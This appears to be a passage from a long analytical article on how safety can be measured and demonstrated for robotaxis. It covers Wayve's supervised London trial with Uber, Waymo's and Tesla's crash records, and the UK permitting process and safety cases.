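q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + …

Taking over because a passenger feels sick adds almost nothing to this sum, while stopping the car from hitting a cyclist adds nearly 1. A plain count of interventions treats the two as equal, which is one reason California's disengagement figures are hard to use.

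### The van doors

The customer's ride shows how difficult q can be to estimate. The car had already braked when the driver took control. Without the driver, it might have stopped short of the doors and driven round them once the way was clear. It might have stopped and stayed there, blocking the side road until somebody helped, though that help would not have been urgent. Or it might have set off too early and hit a door or the person opening it.

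Wayve's statement that the driver chose to intervene doesn't help decide between the three cases, because a careful driver would choose to intervene in all of them. The alarm could be a better clue, but Arise News doesn't explain what set it off. If it was a request for the driver to take over, the software had reached some limit, and Wayve's statement leaves out an important part of what happened. If it was only a warning about hard braking, it is little help.

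Wayve presumably has the sensor recording, so its engineers could load the scene into a simulator and let the software continue from the moment the driver took over. They could run it a thousand times with slightly different door movements and count the collisions. If there were 20, q would be about 0.02. This method is much better than asking the driver, but it depends on how accurately the simulator models van doors and the people behind them. A company that wants to remove the driver also benefits from a small q, so an outside assessor could check a random sample of the takeovers, including ones Wayve had classed as unnecessary.

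AFP quotes Kaity Fischer, a Wayve executive, on the takeover near Big Ben: "This is exactly why we start with safety operators behind the wheel." That is a fair defence of the supervised stage, but it doesn't settle whether the car would have made a mistake at the junction. AFP's report doesn't describe what the car was doing when the operator stepped in.

Supervisors probably intervene more often because they, as the licensed drivers, stay legally responsible. If they wait to see whether the software will cope, they risk their own licences and other people's safety. Most sensible people would take over early, and each early takeover prevents anyone from observing what the software would have done.

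### Why a good system is hard to supervise

The supervisor's catch rate h probably falls as the software gets better, because people are poor at watching for things that rarely happen.

The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated this in an experiment he published in 1948. For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and had to press a key whenever it made an occasional double step. They missed more of the double steps after the first half hour. Watching a car drive is more interesting, but it also involves long periods of doing nothing followed by a sudden need to act.

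In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been distracted by her phone. It also faulted Uber's oversight of its drivers and its lack of measures against complacency. The crash shows that having a person in the driver's seat isn't enough to ensure safety, but it isn't evidence about Wayve's driving, because Uber had developed that car's software itself.

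A supervisor may have little to do. If the software needs help once every two hours, a supervisor on a ten-hour shift takes over five times. If it improves to once every 50 hours, that falls to about once in a five-day week. After a few months of this, anyone would find it hard not to trust the car.

Attention also affects how far the car travels before the supervisor acts. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from 20 mph takes a little under 6 metres. A supervisor who needs one second to react stops the car in about 15 metres altogether. One who is looking elsewhere and needs two and a half seconds takes 28 metres. If a van door opens 20 metres ahead and the software fails to brake, only the first supervisor stops in time.

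The launch-week rides suggest that supervisors' habits varied, with hands ready in one car and on a lap in another. The difference may matter less than it seems, because a driver with his hands on his lap can still be watching the road intently, and the foot near the brake often matters more. London also gives supervisors plenty to look at, so their minds may wander less than on an empty motorway. But the supervisor on Autocar's ride went almost an hour without needing to act, longer than it took Mackworth's subjects to start missing more signals.

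Fading attention would also distort the data. A falling intervention rate could mean that the software had improved, or that the supervisors had stopped noticing its smaller mistakes. Wayve could distinguish the two by automatically searching every recording for close passes and hard braking, whether or not the supervisor intervened. If interventions halved while the number of passes within a metre of a cyclist stayed the same, fading attention would be the more likely explanation.

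### A year without a serious crash

If the trial ends without a serious injury, the value of that result will depend on how many miles the cars have driven.

If serious injuries happen at random at an average rate of r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn). The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

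e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = 2.996 and r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no events in n miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

If each of the trial's 15 cars drives 150 miles a day, which is ten hours at an average of 15 mph, the fleet's total for the year is

15 × 150 × 365 = 821,250 miles

and the bound is 3/821,250, or about 3.7 per million miles. This assumes that every car works every day. If only the 12 cars from the first week keep running, the total falls to 657,000 miles and the bound rises to 4.6.

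For comparison, London's roads had about 110 deaths and 3,700 serious injuries in 2024, according to official figures, and carry roughly 20 billion vehicle miles of traffic a year. That is about 0.19 deaths or serious injuries per million miles, or 0.0055 counting deaths alone.

| | Deaths and serious injuries | Deaths only |
|---|---|---|
| London rate per million vehicle miles | 0.19 | 0.0055 |
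| Upper bound after a clean trial year | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Bound divided by London rate | 19 | 660 |
| Clean miles needed to bring the bound down to the London rate | 16 million | 545 million |
| Time needed with 15 cars | 19 years | 660 years |

The comparison is rough because the London rates count injured people, and one crash can injure several. The rates also average over motorcyclists, lorries, drunk drivers and professional drivers on every kind of road. A fairer comparison would use minicabs on the same streets at the same hours. Adjustments like these could easily double or halve the required mileage, but they could not change it by a factor of 19.

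We should expect a year without deaths or serious injuries even from a mediocre fleet. At London's average rate, 821,250 miles would produce 0.16 deaths or serious injuries, which gives an 86% chance of a year with none. A fleet five times as dangerous would still have a 46% chance. A single serious injury wouldn't prove much either. It would raise the upper bound on the rate to about 5.8 per million miles, but investigators would learn more from the circumstances of the crash.

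Showing that a fleet is safer than average takes longer than showing that it is no worse, because a fleet with a realistic record will have some serious crashes. If the cars were twice as safe as London's average traffic, their crashes over 63 million miles would typically involve six deaths or serious injuries, compared with 12 for average traffic. Fifteen cars would need 77 years to drive that far. The 95% upper bound for six events is 11.8, just under 12, so the difference would become convincing at about that mileage.

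All these figures describe the software and the supervisor together, and they hold only if the system doesn't change. If Wayve installed six updates during the year and counted only one version's miles, that version would have about 117,000 miles and a bound of 26 per million miles.

Studying supervisors' interventions wouldn't be enough to show that the software alone matches London's average rate of deaths and serious injuries. Suppose supervisors take over once every 50 miles, or 16,425 times in the year. For the software to match that average, no more than about one takeover in 100,000 could have prevented a death or serious injury. The trial would have too few takeovers to establish such a small fraction, even if engineers could replay every one perfectly. But it could reveal that the software is far from ready. If one takeover in 1,000 had prevented a serious injury, there would be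 about 16 such cases, and reviewers should be able to find at least some of them.

### What 15 cars can still teach

The trial is much better at measuring common faults. A fault that happens once every 1,000 miles would turn up about 820 times in the year, enough to estimate its rate to within 7%. One that happens once every 10,000 miles would turn up about 80 times, enough to estimate its rate to within about 22%. Needless hard braking, hesitating at a mini-roundabout and stopping in a yellow box junction could all be common enough to measure this way. Wayve could then check whether an update had fixed one fault but made another worse, if it ran each version for long enough.

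The Verge's reporter noticed that the car was timid, which is worth measuring too. A car that waits too long at junctions may never hit anything, but it annoys the drivers behind and tempts them into risky overtaking. Supervisors may not intervene when a car hesitates, so waiting times would have to be measured from the recordings, not the takeover count.

A robotaxi has to pick up and drop off riders, which a test drive can leave out. The car has to find somewhere legal to stop near a rider who may be standing on a red route or beside a cycle lane. When the rider gets out, an opening door can hit a passing cyclist. If the fleet makes about 110,000 trips in the year, a problem that affects one pick-up in 500 would appear around 220 times. The trial will test how the software handles these stops only if the software chooses the stopping place itself. If supervisors routinely steer the last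 few metres to the kerb, the results will mostly reflect the supervisors' parking.

Ambulances raise a similar difficulty. Khastgir says in Arise News' report that human drivers sometimes mount the kerb to let one through, which is "not perfectly legal", and asks how a self-driving car would respond. Fifteen cars working in London every day should meet plenty of emergency vehicles, but licensed drivers who hear a siren will be strongly tempted to take over at once. If they do, the trial will record hundreds of cases of humans giving way to ambulances. Wayve could get useful data by letting the software begin the manoeuvre when there is ample room, or by staging the encounter on a test track.

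The service can also show how passengers behave. According to City AM's *Wayve*, Fischer said before the launch that newcomers film the steering wheel at first but are back on their phones "about three minutes in". This is good for business, and passengers don't need to watch the road. Uber can check his account against how many ordinary riders switch to another car before pick-up, how many complain, and how many choose a Wayve car again. People who signed up beforehand are probably keener than the average Londoner, so their results need to be separated from those of other riders.

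The supervisor in the front seat also affects how passengers behave. Riders can ask the supervisor why the car has stopped, and they are less likely to leave a door open or refuse a seat belt when someone is watching. A private hire licence requires the driver to be at the wheel, so Uber can't move the supervisor out of sight on test rides to learn how people behave when they are alone in the car.

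## What driverless fleets elsewhere add

Waymo's cars in the United States carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so their crash record shows how a driving system performs when no supervisor can correct it. Tesla's robotaxis use learned software that is closer to Wayve's, but outsiders know much less about how far they drive and how often they crash.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares how many crashes the cars had, regardless of fault, with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

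| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The ranges treat the human rate as exact, so they reflect only chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes.

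Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths, so it doesn't report them separately. At London's average rate, 271.3 million miles would produce only one or two deaths.

The human figures come from police records and traffic estimates for the same counties. Waymo's researchers count the passenger vehicles that crashed on roads other than freeways and divide by the miles passenger vehicles drove on those roads. They then give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They also assume that the police never hear about 32% of crashes with any injury, which raises the human rate for those crashes by almost half.

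The newest peer-reviewed study that Waymo cites for this method, by its own researchers Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and split crashes into 11 types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Injury crashes of that type fell by 96% (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Serious-injury crashes of all types fell by 85%, but that interval ran from 39% to 99%. Waymo now has almost five times the mileage, so the range in the table is much narrower.

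### How well the comparison holds up

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, did its own analysis of companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024, which it describes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The IIHS counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the 736 on public roads with the automation engaged. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

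In San Francisco, though, the IIHS found Waymo's crash rate only 35% lower, and in Austin, where there were few crashes, it was 4% higher. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The IIHS included crashes that only damaged property and used older data, which could explain part of the gap. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers may explain some more, since its adjusted figure is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. But even if the San Francisco benchmark were double what it should be, Waymo's injury crash rate there would still be 80% lower than that of human drivers.

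Without the correction for unreported injuries, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%, down from 82%.

Another objection is that average drivers include drunk people and people in old cars. Waymo replies that the average shows what its cars change on today's roads, and that nobody publishes comparable data for sober drivers or taxi drivers. Insurance claims help address the point about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models.

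A robotaxi also has nobody inside to injure when it is between passengers. Waymo points out that airbags go off in empty cars too, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did. The comparison still leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, as when a driver swerves round a stopped robotaxi and hits someone else. Waymo leaves them out because police records don't count untouched vehicles either.

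Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. This limits where the result applies but doesn't weaken it for the cities in the data. The difference in serious crashes would disappear only if the human benchmark were about 19 times too high.

### What went wrong, and why

Crash rates leave out many failures in which a car blocks a road or breaks the law without hitting anything. Waymo had several such failures in 2025 and 2026.

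In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after some had hit gates, chains and similar barriers. A map could show a permanent gate, but the sensors should detect it even if the map doesn't, so the fault was more likely in how the software recognised barriers or planned around them.

Waymo recalled its software again that December because cars had driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing, which American law forbids. Austin's school district had counted at least 19 cases. No map can show where a bus will stop. The rule is easy to write down, so the software probably misjudged when it applied. One case in January 2026, however, was a failure of operations. According to federal investigators, the car prompted a remote worker to confirm whether the bus's signals were active, and the worker wrongly answered no.

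The shortage of remote staff during San Francisco's power cut was also an operational failure, while the errors at freeway roadworks came from the software.

Late in 2025 a Waymo car with passengers drove through a police stand-off in Los Angeles. A person would understand from the officers' behaviour that the street was closed, even without a barrier. Teaching a car to recognise this is mainly a learning problem, because such scenes are rare and varied, though the police could also have a quick way to tell the company to keep its cars out. The London Assembly's transport committee heard evidence of "disjointed interactions with emergency services".

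The website thevergetoday.pages.dev, which copies articles from The Verge, describes a Waymo car hitting a child outside a school in Santa Monica. The car was travelling at about 17 mph when it braked, and Waymo says it had slowed to about 6 mph when it hit the child, who reported minor injuries. If it braked at 7 metres per second squared, it travelled 3.6 metres while slowing to 6 mph and needed another half a metre to stop. From 16 mph, it would have stopped in about 3.6 metres. An HD map can store the position of a school, so Waymo could have made its cars approach more slowly.

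An outdated map doesn't appear to be the main cause of any of these failures. Wayve's cars will also have to recognise barriers and police scenes, and once the cars run without a driver, Wayve or Uber will need its own remote staff.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's software, like Wayve's, uses one network trained end to end and doesn't depend on an HD map. Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles, made up of Model Ys and Cybercabs, Tesla's purpose-built two-seat robotaxis. The figure doesn't separate cars with an employee aboard from those without.

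Tesla's and Wayve's systems differ in ways that affect safety. Tesla's cars drive with cameras alone, but the London Mach-Es also have radar, which can still measure how fast a car ahead is approaching if low sun dazzles the forward cameras. Tesla also builds its own cars and collects recordings from millions of customers who drive them, whereas Wayve depends on other companies for its cars and some of its data.

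NHTSA opened its file in October after a petition alleged, based on three videos, that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. The agency is still deciding whether to investigate. A network could learn from human drivers to speed past schools, but a rule-based planner with the wrong school hours would speed past them too.

Tesla's Cybercabs were in eight crashes in the two months after launch (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a test driver.

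These counts are hard to interpret without mileage. Four Cybercab crashes would be a rate of 20 per million miles if the cars drove 200,000 miles in driverless service, but only two per million if they drove 2 million. The IIHS says that Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage and other companies do not, which makes it impossible to know how often those companies' cars crash.

Federal crash reports also cover very different events. In Dallas in September 2026, a Tesla robotaxi drove over a pothole near roadworks at about 29 mph, and one of the two riders said they had sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four other Tesla reports, one of them classed as a remote-operator collision. If a remote human was steering, that crash is evidence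 about Tesla's operations but very little evidence about its neural network.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article, gives the most negative assessment, arguing that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles driven. Its author is a persistent critic of Tesla, and a rising crash rate could also result from a move to harder streets or the removal of employees from the cars. So Tesla has shown that a learned system using only cameras can carry passengers without a driver, but there is no good public estimate of how safely it does so.

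### Waymo and Baidu in London

Waymo (2025) announced plans to offer driverless rides in London in 2026. According to newmobility.news' *Waymo to launch self-driving taxis in London in 2026* (2025), it planned to start testing in an area of 259 square kilometres (100 square miles). That is about a sixth of the city. Coast FM's *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026) reported that Waymo had around 24 cars there in January, all driven by people to map the streets and collect data. The fleet later grew to about 100.

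Waymo's software began driving in London in April, with trained specialists at the wheel. By then, people had driven the company's cars tens of thousands of miles in the city, and Waymo had used recordings from those drives to train the software in a simulation of the city, according to Waymo (2026).

Its timetable then called for a commercial service in September. Popa's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (2026) reported that by mid-September no operator had permission to sell driverless rides in London. TfL has to consent to any such service, and its director of strategy, Christina Calderato, had said in July that she didn't think it was "in a rush to get the guidelines out". In October, the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) still gave no date for that guidance. Kersley reported in September that driverless taxis would not arrive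 that year, and blamed technical problems as well as disputes inside TfL and City Hall.

A launch in the last weeks of 2026 is therefore very unlikely. TfL has six weeks to answer a formal request for consent, so it could take until mid-January to answer one received in early December.

Baidu, the Chinese company behind the Apollo Go robotaxis, needs the same approvals. Uber and Lyft both announced in December 2025 that they planned to test its cars in London during 2026. Apollo Go would be London's second system of the older kind, which uses lidar and detailed maps, and Uber could offer it on the same app as Wayve's.

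The London Assembly's committee is unconvinced that safety results from American cities will carry over to London's roads. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived, also questioned the operators' claims in his evidence. The doubt is reasonable, mainly because London drives on the left and has streets with room for only one car. London's crowds are a weaker reason, because San Francisco is as crowded for its size.

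### Why the fleets are hard to compare

| | Waymo in the US | Tesla in the US | Wayve in London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar | Cameras | Cameras and radar |
| Relies on an HD map | Yes | No | No |
| Human backup | Remote staff | Remote operators, and employees in some cars | Licensed driver at the wheel |
| First public rides | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 |

If Waymo turned out to crash a fifth as often as Tesla, its map could explain the difference, but so could its lidar or its five extra years of practice. Wayve's results would be even harder to compare because they come from a different city and a supervisor prevents some crashes.

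Until the reporting rules were amended in 2025, American robotaxi companies had to report events as minor as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, so a count from 2024 isn't comparable with one from 2026, even for the same fleet. Companies can also withhold details. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) question how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. The three fatal crashes involved Tesla's driver assistance, so they don't belong in its robotaxi record.

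*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require the missing mileage and works for every company that files reports. But a larger share of crashes doesn't necessarily mean a higher rate. Rear-end collisions make up 17% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 48% of Waymo's, yet Waymo has about half as many of them per mile as human drivers do. Their share is larger because other types of crash fell even further.

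### Data that would allow a fair comparison

Uber may offer the best opportunity to compare Wayve's and Baidu's cars. If it offers both in London, it could randomly assign each willing rider to one or the other, which would give both fleets a similar mix of streets, hours and weather. The fleets would need the same supervision rules, and each company would have to publish its mileage by street and software version, along with every collision, takeover and request for remote help. An outside body should classify these events without knowing which company's car was involved.

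Injury crashes would still take a long time to accumulate. Suppose one fleet matches Waymo's American rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the other has twice that rate. Each would have to drive about 34 million miles to give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need more than six years to cover that distance.

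Comparing how often the two fleets brake hard would produce a result much sooner. If one fleet brakes hard once every 1,000 miles and the other twice as often, about 23,000 miles per fleet would be enough to detect the difference, and 15 cars could drive that distance in ten days. Researchers would first have to establish that hard braking predicts injuries equally well for both systems, because a cautious car may often brake hard without hitting anyone.

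Even this would compare two companies' whole systems. To isolate the map's effect, one company would have to run the same software on the same streets with and without the map. Waymo is well placed to do this because it has both the maps and experimental models that don't use them.

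## What must be shown before the driver can leave

Under their present licences, Wayve's London cars need a person at the wheel however well the software drives. To run the cars without one, Wayve and Uber must get a different kind of permission from the government. They will have to support their application with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

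### Two legal routes

The current service operates under minicab law and a government code of practice for testing automated vehicles. Connick (2026), writing on behalf of Britain's transport department in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, explains that companies need no special permit to test on public roads, but must obey existing traffic law and have a competent, licensed person ready to take control. Under the code, they should also keep a safety case for each trial. The code isn't legally binding, though a court may consider whether a company followed it.

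The code alone would let that person sit outside the car, but the cars' private hire licences require someone in the driver's seat. TfL approved the cars with that requirement in place, so its approval isn't evidence that the software could drive without anyone there.

The other route is an automated passenger services (APS) permit under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Companies have been able to apply since 15 May 2026, when the regulations (SI 2026/439) took effect. Minicab law doesn't apply to a service that runs under this permit, according to *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guidance for local authorities. The scheme also covers trials with a safety driver, so Uber and Wayve could have sought a permit for their present service. They used minicab licences instead, which avoided a national application and a formal request for TfL's consent.

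The permit scheme is a pilot until the rest of the Act takes effect, which the government plans for the second half of 2027. Until then, a permit is likely to last 12 to 18 months at most.

### From first talks to a permit

The table summarises the process in the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) assesses the car and its software, and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) assesses the passenger service. They can do much of this work in parallel.

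| Step | Who decides | What the applicant has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Early talks | Nobody yet | Details of the car, software, operating area and business plans |
| Vehicle special order, which exempts the car from rules such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended | VCA, for the Transport Secretary | A safety case, a safety management system and proof that the operator can handle problems |
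| Listing as self-driving | Transport Secretary | Evidence that the car can drive safely and lawfully with nobody monitoring it |
| Local consent | TfL, for a taxi-like service in London | Whatever TfL considers relevant |
| APS permit | DVSA | Plans for passengers' safety, accessibility, complaints and emergencies, plus evidence of sound finances and good repute |

To assess the software, the VCA audits how the company develops and checks the system, reviews the safety case, and then runs spot tests on roads, on a track and in simulation. The spot tests are more useful if the company doesn't know the details beforehand, because it could otherwise train the network on them.

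Remote staff may only advise the car, so a company can't move the safety driver to an office to watch a screen, ready to brake. The special order also covers individually identified vehicles, so approval for a Mach-E wouldn't automatically extend to the Nissan Leafs that the companies plan to bring to London.

The software must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", an idea British law already uses to define careless driving. This standard is higher than the average driver's record, which is the benchmark for Waymo's American results. Even if Wayve matched those results, it would still have to show that a careful driver wouldn't have done better. The government hasn't turned the standard into a number of crashes per mile.

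### TfL's six weeks

If TfL doesn't answer a formal request for consent within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. A refusal with written reasons ends the application, and the Act provides no specific right of appeal.

TfL can only say yes or no to a request, so it and the operator have to negotiate any changes before the operator submits it. TfL may consider the number of cars, where they operate, where they wait between trips and how the service fits local policy. National agencies judge whether the car can drive itself safely, so TfL doesn't have to. The Law Commissions recommended this division, and Connick gives consistency across the country and the need for expertise as reasons for it.

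*London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (Wright, 2026) quotes TfL's Christina Calderato as saying that TfL can't put conditions on a permit and has no continuing role once the cars are on the street. The guidance gives TfL slightly more influence. If TfL agrees to 50 cars and the operator later wants 200, DVSA has to ask for TfL's consent again. But if DVSA wants to restrict or suspend a service after a crash, it only has to consider TfL's views.

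### Where applications stand

None of the three prospective operators (Wayve with Uber, Waymo, and Freenow with Baidu) had formally applied to DVSA by mid-October, according to Wright, and no application had become public by early December. In July the trade body techUK (2026) referred to pilot applications "now under consideration", but it may have meant the early talks, which the government expects to be extensive.

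The government originally promised services without a safety driver for spring 2026. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL caused the delay by not producing guidelines for consent, but Kersley found this explanation too simple. Without the guidelines, operators don't know what TfL will ask for, which makes it harder to prepare an application, but they can still work on their safety cases, which go to the national agencies.

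### Building a safety case

A safety case breaks one broad claim, such as "this car is safe enough to carry passengers in inner London without a driver", into narrower, testable claims. These are necessary because Uber's small trial fleet can't drive nearly enough miles to measure the rate of serious injuries directly.

Engineers first define the conditions in which the system will operate. They list what could go wrong in those conditions, decide what the car must do about each hazard, and collect evidence that it does. According to Burges Salmon, a law firm, the safety case must also cover remote supervision, maintenance and software updates, and operators must keep showing that the service is safe throughout the pilot.

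One such claim is that the system gives way at zebra crossings. The numbers in this example are invented, and Wayve's own safety case may be organised differently.

The company wants to operate day and night on roads with speed limits up to 30 mph, in any weather except snow. It claims that under those conditions the car gives way to people on zebra crossings at least as reliably as a competent and careful driver. Because snow is excluded, the company must also show that the car detects when snow starts to hide the stripes and then finds somewhere safe to stop.

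The car could drive onto a crossing while someone is using it. It might miss the stripes in the glare from a wet road, miss a child behind a railing, or misjudge whether a person is about to step out. In these cases the equipment works as designed but the car drives badly. The brakes could also fail after the network has planned a good stop. The Department for Transport asks applicants to deal with both bad driving and equipment failure.

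Engineers then turn the hazard into measurable requirements. With half a second to react and gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, a car needs about 25 metres to stop from 20 mph and 52 metres from 30 mph. One requirement could be that the car starts slowing at least that far from the crossing whenever a person on it is visible. Another would limit the car's speed wherever something blocks its view of the kerb, to cover people who come into view later.

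Next, they decide which situations to test:

- three levels of light
- three kinds of weather
- six kinds of pedestrian, including children and wheelchair users
- four positions on or near the crossing
- three degrees of obstruction
- three approach speeds

These make 1,944 combinations. If engineers test each one 100 times with small changes in timing and position, they need 194,400 runs. At five minutes each, the runs would occupy a test track day and night for almost two years, so nearly all of them must be simulated. The company must also show that the simulator is good enough. It could repeat a few dozen runs on a track with a dummy pedestrian and check that the car begins braking at the same point as it did in simulation.

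### Evidence from the road

Uber's current trial can provide a lot of evidence for a claim this narrow. If each of the 15 cars meets 40 occupied zebra crossings a day, the fleet will meet 219,000 of them in a year. If the software gives way every time without help, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about one in 73,000. Encounters in which the supervisor took over can't count as successes.

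A driverless fleet of 500 cars would encounter pedestrians at crossings 20,000 times a day. If the cars failed to give way once in every 73,000 encounters, the fleet would have one failure about every four days. Most of these failures would probably injure nobody, because the pedestrian would stop or the car would pass well clear. The company would still need to know how often careful human drivers make the same mistake, perhaps by filming traffic at the same crossings.

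The overall rate can also hide poor performance with a particular group. If wheelchair users account for 0.5% of the encounters, the year includes only about 1,095 encounters with them. A perfect record in those encounters would rule out only failure rates above about one in 365. This is a practical reason for Khastgir's insistence on representative data. Ordinary driving would add these encounters slowly, so engineers would do better to add wheelchair users to simulated scenes and invite some to take part in track tests at safe distances.

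### Where a single network makes this harder

In a modular stack, engineers can collect evidence for each stage of giving way. With one network, they have fewer places to look.

| Narrower claim | Evidence from a modular stack | Evidence from a single network |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the crossing | Check the map and the detector against a survey of real crossings | Check an intermediate output, if there is one |
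| It recognises the person | Count the people that the detector misses in labelled recordings | Add and remove the person in simulated scenes and compare the planned paths |
| It decides to give way | Inspect the rule and test the planner | Test the whole system in many scenarios |
| It stops in time | Track tests | Track tests |

The third row matters most. An engineer can read a rule that forbids entering an occupied crossing and know that it applies at every crossing the system recognises. A network that passes 194,400 tests may still fail in a combination of conditions nobody tested, such as a wheelchair user emerging from behind a bus at dusk in rain. A modular stack can fail there too, especially if its detector is a neural network. But engineers know that its planner will respond correctly once the detector has reported the person.

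Wayve's "safety map" could support the case for removing the driver if it marks a crossing as unsafe when someone is on it. Engineers would have to show that the planned path depends on the map, because a network could produce a correct map and still choose a path through an unsafe area. A separate program could stop the car if the planned path entered an area marked unsafe. That program would be simple enough to test thoroughly, and the case for removing the driver would no longer depend entirely on one network. Wayve's reluctance to add hand-written safety rules is likely to make that case harder to write.

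Wayve's published safety work is strongest on data coverage. The method it developed with WMG could show that the training data has too few examples of wheelchair users at night, but not whether the network has learned to stop for them. Wayve's internal "safety licensing" of new models should address that. But the government's guidance doesn't ask applicants to publish their safety cases, so the public may never learn what a model must achieve to pass.

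### When the network changes

A safety case applies to a particular version of the software. If engineers correct the position of one crossing on an HD map, they can argue that the car's behaviour elsewhere will stay the same, but they can't assume this after retraining a network.

When engineers compare an old and a new version of the driving system, they have to look at the individual failures and their consequences as well as the totals. Suppose the old version fails ten of the 194,400 simulated runs, and the new version fixes eight of those failures but introduces five others. The total falls to seven, but the company shouldn't release the new version if the five failures it introduced all involve children and the eight it fixed were cases of stopping slightly late.

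Each update also weakens the road evidence. If seven versions share the trial year equally, each has about 31,000 encounters at occupied crossings, and the upper bound on the failure rate, given a perfect record, rises from one in 73,000 to about one in 10,000. Wayve could argue that some evidence carries over, because successive versions probably behave alike in most situations. It could support this claim by running old and new versions on the same recordings and showing how rarely their plans differ.

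Under the pilot scheme, companies must notify the VCA before making certain software changes, and the agency decides case by case which changes count. A strict approach would discourage monthly retraining and give each version time to build up a record, but leave known faults in the cars for longer. For a network like Wayve's, it seems sensible to treat every retraining as notifiable at first, then relax the requirement if the early updates cause no surprises.

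### Watching the cars after launch

Khastgir wants to use "post-deployment monitoring" to apply lessons from the supervised service to the launch of driverless cars, according to the University of Warwick. He also sees a role for TfL's knowledge of the city. In the zebra example, software could search every recording for a car that failed to slow for someone on a crossing. The company should decide beforehand how many such cases would make it restrict the service, because it will be tempted to explain them away once passengers depend on the cars.

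Under the pilot scheme, permit holders must report collisions, injuries and dangerous near misses within 24 hours. They must also report traffic offences, such as failing to give way to someone on a zebra crossing, without unreasonable delay. But a pedestrian who steps back from the kerb will seldom call the police, so the regulator would depend on the company to find the case in its own recordings.

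Operators must also report their journeys and monitor mileage, including the miles driven between passengers. Outsiders could use the mileage to calculate crash rates, which they can't do for Tesla's robotaxis. The Department for Transport may share the data with researchers and the public under agreements with each operator, but it hasn't promised to publish everything.

### The London Assembly's inquiry

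In its final report, published on 12 October 2026, the London Assembly's transport committee said it had not heard enough evidence to conclude that London should welcome driverless passenger services. It had heard from operators, officials and independent experts. According to Newham Citizen, Ben Loewenstein of Waymo told the committee that Britain's requirements were arguably the strictest any operator faces. He may be right, but strict requirements are reassuring only once a company has met them, and no operator had yet formally applied.

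The committee heard about hesitant cars and unexpected manoeuvres, and worried that these would add to congestion and danger. Many of its other concerns have little to do with how well the software drives. The cars on trial aren't wheelchair accessible, and without a driver there would be nobody to help an older or disabled passenger get in. The committee was also unconvinced by the operators' plans for passengers who are assaulted, coerced or taken ill. A human driver can notice and respond to these situations, so a company that removes the driver has to provide another way to do both. Permit applicants are asked for these plans separately from the safety case for the software.

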